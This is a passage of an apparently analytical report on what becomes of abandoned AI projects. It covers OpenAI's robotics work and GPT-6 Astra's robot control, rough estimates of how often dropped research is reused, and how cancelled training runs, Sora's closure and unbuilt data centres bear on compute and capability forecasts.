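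In November 2026 the company disbanded the new team as well. It told Fortune that its researchers had started the year expecting to build on models such as Sora, but had since found that general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). The researchers joined OpenAI's main research group, and the hardware staff moved to its product division. The company said it wanted to speed up its work on robots, and Altman still hopes to show a humanoid in 2027. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs before a possible stock market listing, so the technical explanation may be incomplete.

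Sources differ on how long the gap lasted. OpenAI stopped the work in 2020 but didn't announce this until 2021, so some reports on the 2024 restart describe a three-year break. Shao dates the new team to 2024, while 宋 counts only the 166 days since Altman formally announced it.

### How well general models control robots

Within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September 2026, users had it picking up blocks, slicing cucumbers and solving a Rubik's Cube in simulation (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Earlier language models had mostly given high-level instructions that a specialised model carried out, but Astra could specify the exact positions a robot's gripper should move to.

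The most informative test for humanoid robots is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and playing a tune on a toy piano. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

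GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra was perfect at playing the piano, using an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. OpenAI's original goal was a robot that could do basic housework, and that goal has not been reached on two of the most relevant tasks, even in simulation.

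The original team knew that success in simulation may not carry over to real machines, but the robotics company XDOF has also tested Astra on physical robots. It had Astra operate two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 trials of each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model could also unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

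General models have also overtaken many systems built specifically for robots. O'Shei's *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (2026) reports an Nvidia study in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time on a simulated object-handling test, compared with 51.0% for specialised models. In November 2026, language models held the top two places in an index of robot-control systems, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

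They still have practical drawbacks. Williams notes that Astra paused for seconds at a time to plan its next movement and was far too large to run on a robot's own computer. O'Shei cites the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake's point that robotics companies on factory floors collect site-specific data that general datasets can't reproduce. Specialised models may therefore remain useful for a long time, particularly where a robot has to react quickly.

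### When a goal returns without the knowledge

In 2019 OpenAI had a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube, and seven years later its model Astra could solve one in simulation. The evidence mostly suggests that Astra's ability came from a different approach rather than from the earlier robotics research. The robot hand learned one task through an enormous amount of simulated practice, whereas Astra is a general model. OpenAI says its researchers discovered during 2026 that Astra could control robots, after expecting to need video models for this.

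An earlier project's goal returns when someone achieves it or seriously tries again. Knowledge is reused only when something specific from the earlier project, such as a method, a dataset or a person's know-how, goes into the later one. Astra would probably have turned out much the same without the original robotics team, although three possible links are worth examining.

The first possibility is that robots run by language models still rely on older methods. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. Engineers often train such controllers in randomised simulations, an approach that OpenAI's original team helped develop. Systems that depend on such controllers may well use some of that earlier work. Many university and company researchers who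 worked on the same methods would also deserve credit.

There is also a weak connection through code. Astra scored 74.8% in the Nvidia study while working through Codex, which is now the name of OpenAI's coding agent. It scored 66.3% when it produced the robot's actions directly, according to 宋. Former members of the robotics team helped build the original Codex model, so they may have contributed to robot control by teaching computers to program, though they could have done that without ever having worked on a robot.

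Finally, OpenAI might have trained Astra on data from the San Francisco laboratory. That would be direct reuse, but of the later team's work rather than the original team's. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't check.

Google's experience suggests that OpenAI lost little time by closing its original robotics team. Google kept working on robots in the meantime, and its researchers turned to language models too. In 2022 they used one to break a task into steps that a robot could follow. The next year they took a model already trained on text and images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it could output movements directly. If OpenAI had kept its team, it would probably have ended up waiting for better general models as well.

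### What made the returns possible

The table compares how long each research line took to return and how much the later work drew on the earlier project. The intervals are rough because a research line rarely stops or restarts on a single date.

| Research line | Time until the return | What returned | Reuse of the old knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 17 years after 1969; 23 years from LeCun's 1989 network to the 2012 contest | The method | Strong |
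| US speech programme | 8 years | The goal and part of the method | Strong for beam search and trained people, weaker for statistical models |
| Fifth Generation | About 30 years | The goal of computers that converse and translate | Very little |
| Lisp computers | 28 years | The idea of specialised AI hardware | Very little |
| OpenAI's original robotics team | 4 years to a new team, 6 to a general model that could control robots | The goal | Weak for general models, stronger for methods of training in simulation |

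Cheaper hardware and more data contributed to nearly all of these returns. The main ideas behind neural networks were more than twenty years old by 2012, but the networks needed graphics cards and a large collection of labelled photographs before they could win that year's ImageNet contest. Conversational computers needed more text than the Fifth Generation's planners could have used. Robots benefited from models trained on text, images and code, which made up for some of the missing robot data.

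Cheaper hardware helps only some abandoned projects. It ruined the market for Lisp computers and made the Fifth Generation's machines unattractive, because the advantage of their special designs shrank as ordinary computers improved. It helped neural networks because they kept improving with more compute. An abandoned method that lacked compute is therefore a better candidate for a comeback than one designed to save compute.

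Researchers mattered most to an abandoned line's later success when they kept working on the same problem. Hinton and LeCun stayed with neural networks when few others would, and Reddy was still at Carnegie Mellon when DARPA's money returned. In each case another funder paid for the work, whether a university, a company or another country's research institute. The members of OpenAI's robotics team who moved to Codex were at least as talented, but they were working on a different problem, so their knowledge of robot hands was much less likely to be useful.

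Old ideas made a clear difference in only two of the five cases, neural networks and speech. Research also continued in only those two after the main funder left, so it is hard to tell whether the ideas survived because they were good or because somebody was still working on them.

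## Can a rate be estimated for AI?

Nobody has measured how often abandoned AI projects contribute to later systems. Breaking the rate into parts and putting rough numbers on each gives a range from about one project in a thousand to about one in six. That range is too wide to be much use as an estimate, but the breakdown shows which missing evidence matters most.

### What a measurement would need

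A researcher would first need a full list of abandoned projects, including those never made public. They would have to choose a time window carefully, because a ten-year study of neural networks that began in 1989 would have missed the revival of 2012. They would also need a test for reuse that requires more than a resemblance between two systems. Finally, they would have to judge what would have happened without each project.

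The list is the hardest part to get. In *Position*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) call on machine learning researchers to publish negative results. They point out that a team may quickly drop a new method that fails to beat the best existing one, because the work is unlikely to be published. But successful revivals get written up in histories of the field.

A made-up example shows how much selective coverage can distort a rate. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 abandoned projects contribute to something later, a rate of 1%. Historians and journalists describe eight of those 10, but only 20 of the other 990. Anyone using the written record would find eight contributions among 28 projects and estimate a rate of 29%.

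Citations don't solve the problem, because authors sometimes cite a paper out of courtesy or copy the reference from somebody else's list. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who choose their references largely at random. Some of the simulated papers go almost unnoticed for ten years and then become widely cited, for reasons unrelated to their contents.

### Would somebody else have found it?

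Even real reuse makes little difference if another team was about to have the same idea. Karl and colleagues give the example of GoogLeNet and VGG, two image-recognition networks that separate teams developed at the same time. If one team had given up, the field would still have had the other network.

Famous coincidences like this don't show how common independent discovery is. The best data come from structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins. Before a journal will publish a result, they have to upload it to a shared database, which keeps it hidden until publication. This let Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identify when two teams had finished the same work without knowing about each other. About 5% of 67,297 projects were in such a race. The chance of being scooped between submission and publication was about 3%,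 although structural biologists surveyed estimated it at 27%.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* finds similar rates of 2% to 3% in several studies of academic papers, and much lower rates for patents. If a scientist drops an idea and each year there is a 2% to 3% chance that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54% to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). If the yearly chance is 10%, that falls to 12%.

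Clancy thinks the higher figure may be closer to the truth for ideas that look important in advance, because more people search for them. Hill and Stein's data support this, since the proteins that seemed most promising attracted far more teams. The ideas most likely to be lost are those whose importance nobody could see at the time.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, go further and argue that breakthroughs are more or less bound to happen. They looked for influential papers that had displaced the same earlier work, as papers by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church both displaced Kurt Gödel's, and found that breakthroughs tend to come in groups. But two papers can displace the same work without making the same discovery, and one may have learned from the other. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that of 80 papers a related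 method had flagged as likely simultaneous discoveries, only 34 were independent. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several publications. Li and colleagues also left out conference papers, the form in which machine learning researchers publish much of their work.

Frontier AI developers mostly work on the same few problems, so if one team drops an important idea, there are probably more teams left to pursue it than there would be for the average protein structure. An odd idea that only one team believed in may have no other team to pursue it.

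### Papers that nobody cited for years

The closest thing to a measured rate for machine learning comes from research on "sleeping beauties", papers that get little notice for years and then many citations. This research gives some idea of how often ignored knowledge turns out to be useful, although the papers report finished work rather than abandoned projects.

In *Sleeping beauties in Computer Science* (2017), Dey, Roy and colleagues examined 178,383 papers that had received at least 20 citations by 2011. They counted a paper as a sleeping beauty if its yearly citations, after some smoothing, stayed below a fifth of their eventual peak for the first ten years. They found 5,086 such papers, or 2.85%. Most papers never reach 20 citations, so sleeping beauties make up a much smaller share of all papers, at 0.23% in machine learning and pattern recognition, 0.21% in artificial intelligence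 and 0.69% in algorithms and theory.

The machine learning figure is probably too low for this estimate. The data stop a year before neural networks won the 2012 image-recognition contest, so they exclude any old papers that became popular as a result. Papers from the last ten years of the data had also not been out long enough to qualify.

The definition matters even more than the dates. When Dey and colleagues tried two earlier methods on their data, one found 38,570 sleeping beauties and the other 169,209. If they ran the second on the same 178,383 papers, it classed 95% of them as sleeping beauties, which would make the term meaningless. The methods also disagree about which papers count. The one that found 38,570 agreed with Dey and colleagues' own method on only 465 papers.

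Changing a single threshold also has a large effect. In *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, van Raan and Winnink (2019) started with about 4.3 million medical papers that had averaged no more than one citation a year in their first five years. Only 5,247 of them, roughly 1 in 800, averaged at least five a year over the next five. Among papers published between 1998 and 2002, 1,568 began to be cited often after five years of little citation, and 194 after ten. The number falls roughly with the cube of the length of the low-citation period.

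Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoid thresholds by giving every paper a score. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they divide the paper's shortfall from the line by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none, and they add up the results to get the score.

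Suppose a paper gets no citations in the year it comes out or the nine years after that, then gets ten in year ten, its best year. The line rises by one citation a year, so the score is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9, or 45. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score 0. The top 1% of 22 million papers scored about 33 or more, so this hypothetical paper would be among them, even though it peaked at only ten citations a year.

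Ke and colleagues found no natural gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so any percentage taken from a continuous score depends on where somebody draws the line. This explains why published estimates differ so much. Aghayeva, in *From the vault*, reports that van Raan's 2004 study, which coined the term "sleeping beauties", put the rate at about 0.01% of papers, and that the 2015 work raised it at least a hundredfold. Glänzel, in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, applied a strict definition to 450,000 articles from 1980 and called real cases rare.

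Hu, Chen and Cui (2023), in *Identifying Potential Sleeping Beauties Based on Dynamic Time Warping Algorithm*, compared the citation histories of 5,245 highly cited AI papers with that of a 1905 paper by Einstein. They report 52 or 262 sleeping beauties, but these are the 1% or 5% of papers whose histories most closely matched that of Einstein's paper. The counts therefore depend on the chosen cutoff and can't be used to estimate a rate.

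The chance that a published machine learning paper goes largely unnoticed for a long time and then becomes widely recognized seems well under 1%. The chance that an abandoned project contributes something could be higher, because a project can help one later team without becoming widely known, and most reuse probably doesn't take ten years. It could also be lower, because many abandoned projects leave nothing that outsiders can read. The reuse may also happen in an unexpected field. About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers in Ke and colleagues' data got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

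### A worked range

The rate of interest here is the share of abandoned projects that make a counterfactual contribution to a later AI system. It is the product of four chances:

rate = (something usable survives) × (someone able to use it finds it) × (it affects a later system) × (nobody else would have found it soon)

In the table below, each chance applies only to projects that passed the earlier steps, and "soon" means within five years. All the inputs are illustrative guesses. The low case is meant to resemble a secretive company whose team has scattered, and the high case a laboratory that keeps its staff and records or publishes its results.

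| Input (illustrative) | Low case | High case | Low-case rate if only this input takes its high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something usable survives | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.18% |
| Someone able to use it finds it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| It affects a later system | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| Nobody else would have found it within five years | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| Resulting rate | 0.1% | 17% | – |

Without the last input, the estimate is that 0.5% to 29% of projects leave remains that affect a later system, whether or not they were needed. Both ends of each range are probably too extreme, since they require all the inputs to be low or all to be high.

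The rediscovery values correspond to a yearly chance of about 28% in the low case and 10% in the high case that somebody else has the idea. Both are well above Clancy's figures for ordinary papers, because so many AI developers work on similar problems. With a yearly chance of 3%, the rediscovery value would be 0.86 and the high case would rise to about 25%.

The chance of affecting a later system changes the estimate most, because the inputs are multiplied together and this one's high value is eight times its low value, the largest ratio of any input. Different ranges could produce a different ranking, but there is good reason to be especially unsure about this input because it depends heavily on what counts as an effect. The high value of 0.4 may be too low if it is enough that a negative result saved another team a month, and the low value of 0.05 may be too high if a method has to end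 up in a released model.

Estimating the four inputs from separate groups of projects and multiplying the averages would be a mistake, because the ideas most likely to matter are also the ones other people are most likely to find. Suppose one idea in ten is important, with a 50% chance of affecting a later system and a 20% chance that nobody else would have found it. For each of the other nine, those chances are 5% and 90%. The averages are 9.5% and 83%, and their product is 7.9%. The correct figure is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 5.1%.

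### What other industries can settle

Evidence from other industries helps estimate some of the inputs. The continued citations to departed disk-drive makers show that published knowledge can stay findable after its owner has gone. The 70% resale rate for startups' patents suggests that other companies often want what a failed firm leaves behind, at least when there is a patent to buy. The protein data give a starting estimate for rediscovery, though it is probably too low for AI.

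None of these studies can provide the chance that a surviving idea affects a later AI system. The study of cancelled drug projects comes closest, but it covers only failures that competitors knew about. Figures from other industries therefore can't narrow the range of 0.1% to 17% much.

### A study that could measure the rate

A better estimate would start from a fixed list of AI projects drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers would record each project's aim, method, staff and expected compute when it was approved, and then follow every project on the list, including the uninteresting ones.

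The protein database shows that a secretive field can keep such records if their contents stay hidden for a while. Preregistration, in which researchers file a plan before they run a study, might be an equivalent for machine learning. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) argues for the practice in language-processing research and notes that researchers can keep the plan private until they finish. According to Karl and colleagues, preregistration has not caught on in machine learning, partly because the field moves so fast. An AI developer could more easily use the requests for computing time that its teams already submit, and let an outside auditor publish only totals.

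When a project ended, its team would record why, using the categories that matter for spillovers: failed, short of resources, absorbed into another product, withheld or completed. The auditor would then check once a year whether later projects had used its code, data, weights or documents, and interview the people who ran them. To capture the influence of negative results, the developer could ask every team proposing an experiment whether an earlier failure had changed its plans. The answers would be imperfect, but they would provide information that citation counts don't contain.

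Judging what would have happened anyway is harder. The auditor could also list rejected proposals, particularly those that narrowly missed approval. If their ideas regularly appear at other organisations within five years, the approved projects were probably less necessary than they looked. Some rejected researchers will take their ideas elsewhere, so the auditor would have to separate those cases from independent discoveries.

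The sample wouldn't have to be very large. Among 500 abandoned projects, the low case predicts about 0.5 counterfactual contributions and the high case about 86. If the study found none, the true rate would very likely be below about 0.6%. If it found five, the rate would probably be between 0.3% and 2.3%, assuming the judgements about each project were right.

A cheaper version could start now with an old list, such as all the machine learning grants that a public funder awarded in 2016, and trace what became of the funded projects. Ten years of results are already available. It would provide little evidence about frontier companies, and memories of the less successful projects will have faded, but it would include projects that nobody has had a reason to write about since.

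## Do compute forecasts account for cancelled AI projects?

Most compute forecasts account for cancelled projects, though seldom on purpose. A forecast based on chip sales includes the hardware a cancelled project used, because the chips still exist. A forecast based on released models usually leaves the project out, but it also leaves out similar projects from earlier years, so its growth rate may still be about right. Forecasts based on data centre plans are more likely to be badly wrong, because they can include sites that nobody will build.

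### Counting known models

The simplest forecasting method extends the trend in training compute for the largest models released each year. Epoch AI used data of this kind to estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

Epoch AI adds a model to its database only if it has reliable documentation of the model and evidence that somebody trained it, so a run that a developer cancels without telling anyone never appears. One version of the database listed 3,731 models but had training compute figures for only 1,429 of them. Epoch AI dates models by publication, announcement or release, so a model that its owner withholds for a year may appear a year late.

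Leaving out cancelled runs distorts the estimated growth rate of training compute only if their share of the total changes. Suppose a laboratory releases a model trained with 100 units of compute one year and 500 the next, and each year also cancels a run half as large. Its total grows from 150 to 750 units, which is the same fivefold growth as in its released models. But if it cancels nothing in the first year and a 500-unit run in the second, its total grows tenfold while the released models still show fivefold growth. If more developers withhold finished models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, forecasts based on released models will increasingly underestimate how much training is going on.

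### How Behemoth got into the data

Llama 4 Behemoth, a language model that Meta announced but never released, shows what can happen to a cancelled model in these datasets. In an April 2025 announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta called it the company's most powerful model yet and said it was still training. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of public information about the Llama 4 models, still lists Behemoth as previewed, and Scout and Maverick as released. According to Glenn Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on AI models, Meta gave up on Behemoth because it performed poorly.

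Because Meta had published some details, outsiders could estimate the compute. Behemoth had about 2 trillion parameters, or weights, but used only 288 billion of them for each token, meaning a word or part of a word. Meta's training data contained more than 30 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter per token, so the estimate is:

6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ calculations

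Epoch AI gives the same figure in a list of large models from about mid-2025, with a note that training was still under way and the estimate was preliminary. If Meta stopped before using all the data, the figure is too high.

Behemoth is in the data because Meta talked about it before deciding whether to release it. If Meta had kept quiet, the run would probably be missing. The database's "unreleased" label means only that the public can't use a model, so it doesn't distinguish a failed model from one that its owner is using privately.

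Including Behemoth makes little difference to the trend at the frontier, since Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released two months before Meta announced Behemoth, used about nine times as much training compute. Behemoth's failure also did not mean that Meta would use less compute. In *Meta Superintelligence*, SemiAnalysis calls the model an "epic fail" but expects the growth in Meta's training compute to rival OpenAI's.

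### Most research compute doesn't go into released models

Even a complete list of large training runs would miss most of the compute that goes into developing a model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million went to final training runs, which directly produced released models.

The $5 billion comes from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a research cost spread over several years for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. The original documents were for investors and included projections for the last quarter.

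Most of the $500 million is probably the cost of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour, which give a cost of roughly $390 million. But the cost could be anywhere from $130 million, using all the low values, to $1.2 billion, using all the high ones.

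Stock market filings from two Chinese companies have since provided similar evidence. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses these filings to estimate the share of research compute spending that went on final runs. It was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models, and without them it falls to 12.2%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

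More recent figures for the largest companies show how much they spend on research compute, but not how they divide it among projects. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving customers, based on company projections from late that year. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third estimated to have gone to serving customers.

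Compute outside the final training runs is used for small trials of new methods, synthetic training data, basic research and models that are never released. Many of the trials succeed and the data goes into released models, so the 90% at OpenAI should not be treated as a failure rate. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that compute went to failures.

But the cost of developing a released model includes failures. A developer tries many ideas at a small scale because it can't tell in advance which will work, and a mistake in the final run is much more expensive. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a $100 million final run comes with about $900 million of other research compute. A cancelled run as expensive as GPT-4.5 would have used about 8% of OpenAI's research compute that year, and would fit easily within the part outsiders can't see. A forecaster who starts from the trend in released models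 and then subtracts an allowance for failed runs counts those runs twice.

The compute used to train released models can give the wrong impression of how much research a company is doing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, even though the company's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

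### Counting chips

Chip sales data include the chips used for cancelled projects, because a chip counts the same whether its owner uses it for a successful model, a failed experiment or a chatbot. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts sales of each type of chip into the number of H100s that could do the same number of calculations per second. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

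To estimate how many chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold, Epoch AI divides the company's reported revenue among types of chip, then divides each share by an estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive has given his own figures for chips sold outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the newer Blackwell generation was 2.5 million, about 15% below Nvidia's 3 million, and its estimate for the older Hopper generation was 4.3 million, slightly above Nvidia's 4 million. Errors of this size are tolerable in a forecast in which sales more than double every year.

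The sales totals can still overstate usable compute. They include chips that a buyer has received but not yet installed, such as those in storage because a data centre is late, and they don't subtract chips that owners have retired.

A chip total is also a poor guide to any one laboratory's compute, because most of the world's AI chips are not in use at frontier laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute each of five developers uses. It estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Cancelling a project changes a laboratory's figure only if the laboratory gives up some of its chips.

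### Counting buildings

Data centre plans give earlier warning than chip sales, but they are easy to announce. Robb (2026), in *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built*, reports that companies announced more than 70 AI data centres of over a gigawatt within about a year. Robb also cites an Uptime Institute study that casts doubt on whether half of planned sites will go ahead.

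Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the large sites due to open in 2026 would be late. Companies planned at least 16 gigawatts for the year but had only 5 under construction. If the late sites are of average size, 8 to 11 gigawatts would open on time. The rest could still open later, so removing it permanently from a forecast could understate future capacity.

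Epoch AI accounts for cancelled projects by leaving out any site where construction hasn't begun or completion looks unlikely. Its researchers look for cooling equipment in satellite images, estimate how much heat it can remove, and use that to work out how much power the building can use and how many chips it can hold. Because it excludes these sites, the forecast reaches only two or three years ahead. Epoch AI also estimates that its data covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%.

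Construction can also stop after it starts. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, and Epoch AI took this as a sign of delay rather than cancellation. A delayed site and a cancelled one look the same in overhead images for quite a while.

### Where did Sora's compute go?

OpenAI's closure of Sora, its video service, is the best-documented recent case of a company ending a product to free up compute. OpenAI announced the decision on 24 March 2026 and closed the app and website on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use Sora. OpenAI therefore had to keep some compute on Sora for months after the announcement.

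The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January its monthly downloads had fallen 45%, as Axios notes. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion, but the deal ended before any money changed hands.

OpenAI consistently explained Sora's closure as a decision about how to use its compute. The company told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*). MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) cites a report that Altman told staff the closure would free resources for the next generation of models. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* quotes an interview in which Altman said the company needed to concentrate its compute on "automated researchers and companies" and compared the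 decision with closing the original robotics team to focus on GPT-3.

Another account, by Victor Tangermann, cites the Wall Street Journal and says that OpenAI wanted Sora's compute for coding and business products based on its next model, then code-named Spud. *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026) summarises a July interview in which Altman again said that Sora's compute was needed for coding.

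The dates don't fit well with the idea that Sora's chips trained Spud. On the day of the announcement, Altman told staff that OpenAI had already finished Spud's initial development, as Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. The freed chips could have helped with later training, with running Spud for customers or with the models after it. None of these accounts gives the number of chips, the date they moved or the split between training and serving customers. Sora's researchers, who stayed on, presumably kept some compute.

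There is good evidence that OpenAI intended to reallocate Sora's compute, but only weak evidence about which later model benefited. Even so, a forecaster had no reason to lower their estimate of OpenAI's total compute. The company expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If some of Sora's chips moved from serving videos to research, the closure would have increased OpenAI's research compute.

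### A laboratory with 100 units of compute

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and cancels a project that uses 15. If it keeps the chips, its other work can expand from 85 units to 100, about 18% more. If it cancels halfway through the year, the project has already used half of its annual compute, so other work gets an average of 92.5 units over the year, about 9% more.

The effect on research could be larger. Say the 15 units were running a video app, 45 were serving other customers and 40 were for research. Moving all 15 to research would raise research compute from 40 to 55, or by 38%, while moving them to other customers would leave it unchanged. The total would be 100 in both cases. At the end of 2025, 15% of OpenAI's compute would equal about 260,000 H100s, more than twice the high estimate for the cluster that trained GPT-4.5.

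The laboratory might instead rent the chips to someone else, or cancel an order before the chips arrive. The table assumes the rest of the industry has 900 units. In the last two rows, the 15 units are chips the laboratory had ordered for the project but not yet received.

| What happens to the 15 units | Laboratory's compute for other work | Compute elsewhere | Industry total in use |
|---|---|---|---|
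| The project continues | 85 | 900 | 1,000 |
| The laboratory reallocates them | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| The laboratory rents them out | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |
| They sit idle | 85 | 900 | 985 |
| The laboratory cancels the order and another buyer takes it | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |
| The laboratory cancels the order and nobody makes the chips | 85 | 900 | 985 |

Renting out chips can help a direct competitor. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. This leaves SpaceX with less compute for its own models but doesn't reduce the industry's total.

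Chips are unlikely to sit idle while compute is scarce, partly because laboratories often have to pay for capacity whether they use it or not. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic would still owe billions for compute if its customers left. A company in that position has a strong reason to find another use for the chips or rent them to another organisation.

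Even a cancelled order may cause only a short delay. If the laboratory plans to grow from 100 units to 250 over a year but cancels 15, it ends the year with 235. At the same growth rate, it would reach 250 about 25 days late.

### When a cancellation should lower the forecast

A cancelled project should lower a forecast of the industry's total compute only if it causes fewer chips to be made or leaves finished chips unused for longer because they lack buildings and power. Closing a product or stopping a training run does neither. A forecast for one laboratory should also fall if the laboratory rents out its chips or gives up an order, but the forecast for whoever gets the chips should rise.

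A cancelled run can matter a lot to a forecast of the largest model a company will release by a certain date. Forecasters usually adjust for it by adding a delay, because the company can start another run on the same chips. The length of the delay depends on whether the problem was a bad setting or the whole design, which outsiders often won't know. The company may improve its methods by learning from the failure, but that improvement belongs in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

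How much a cancelled data centre should lower a forecast depends on how much of its capacity the forecast had included. If a forecaster gave a one-gigawatt site a 50% chance of opening on time, they should subtract half a gigawatt when the owner cancels it. A forecaster who had already cut all planned capacity by half should lower the forecast only if cancellations exceed that allowance. If construction pauses, the forecaster should assume a later opening date until there is better evidence that the owner has given up.

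If several large cancellations at once share a cause, they deserve more weight than their combined size suggests. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for compute growth to deviate from its trend. If investors lose confidence, chipmakers may also delay building factories, which would reduce supply for years. If a law instead stopped large training runs but not chip production, the stock of chips could keep growing while the runs were on hold.

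## How should abandoned projects change a forecast of AI capabilities?

Closing a project rarely changes how much compute the industry has, but it can change how well researchers use that compute. Most closures should have little effect on a forecast, because the historical trends that forecasters rely on come from a field that has always abandoned projects, and so already include the usual losses and reuse. A forecast should change mainly when the share of work that is abandoned changes, or when later projects start to recover a larger or smaller part of its value.

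### The equation for new ideas

Economists often model research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the existing stock of ideas. For AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats A as algorithmic efficiency. It notes that better algorithms cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

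The variable I is research effort, such as spending or the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when effort rises. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. λ is usually below 1, partly because researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows, and θ (theta) is a constant that measures how productive research is overall.

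If research effort doubles for good, A eventually becomes 2^(λ/β) times as large as it would have been. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a λ/β of 1.25 for software, which makes that factor about 2.4. For technology in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, which makes the factor only about 1.24.

These parameters are very uncertain. Erdil and colleagues point out that it's often unclear what to count as research effort. Someone studying chess programs who counted only programmers would miss ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields and any growth in experiment compute. In many cases, no measure of effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. The equation is therefore more useful for working out which changes matter than for making precise forecasts.

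### Why a spillover bonus counts the same work twice

Let a be the share of research effort that goes into projects which are later abandoned, and let s be the fraction of that work's value that other projects recover. Useful research effort is then I × (1 − a(1 − s)). If a is 0.4 and s is 0.5, useful effort is 80% of the total. The equation becomes:

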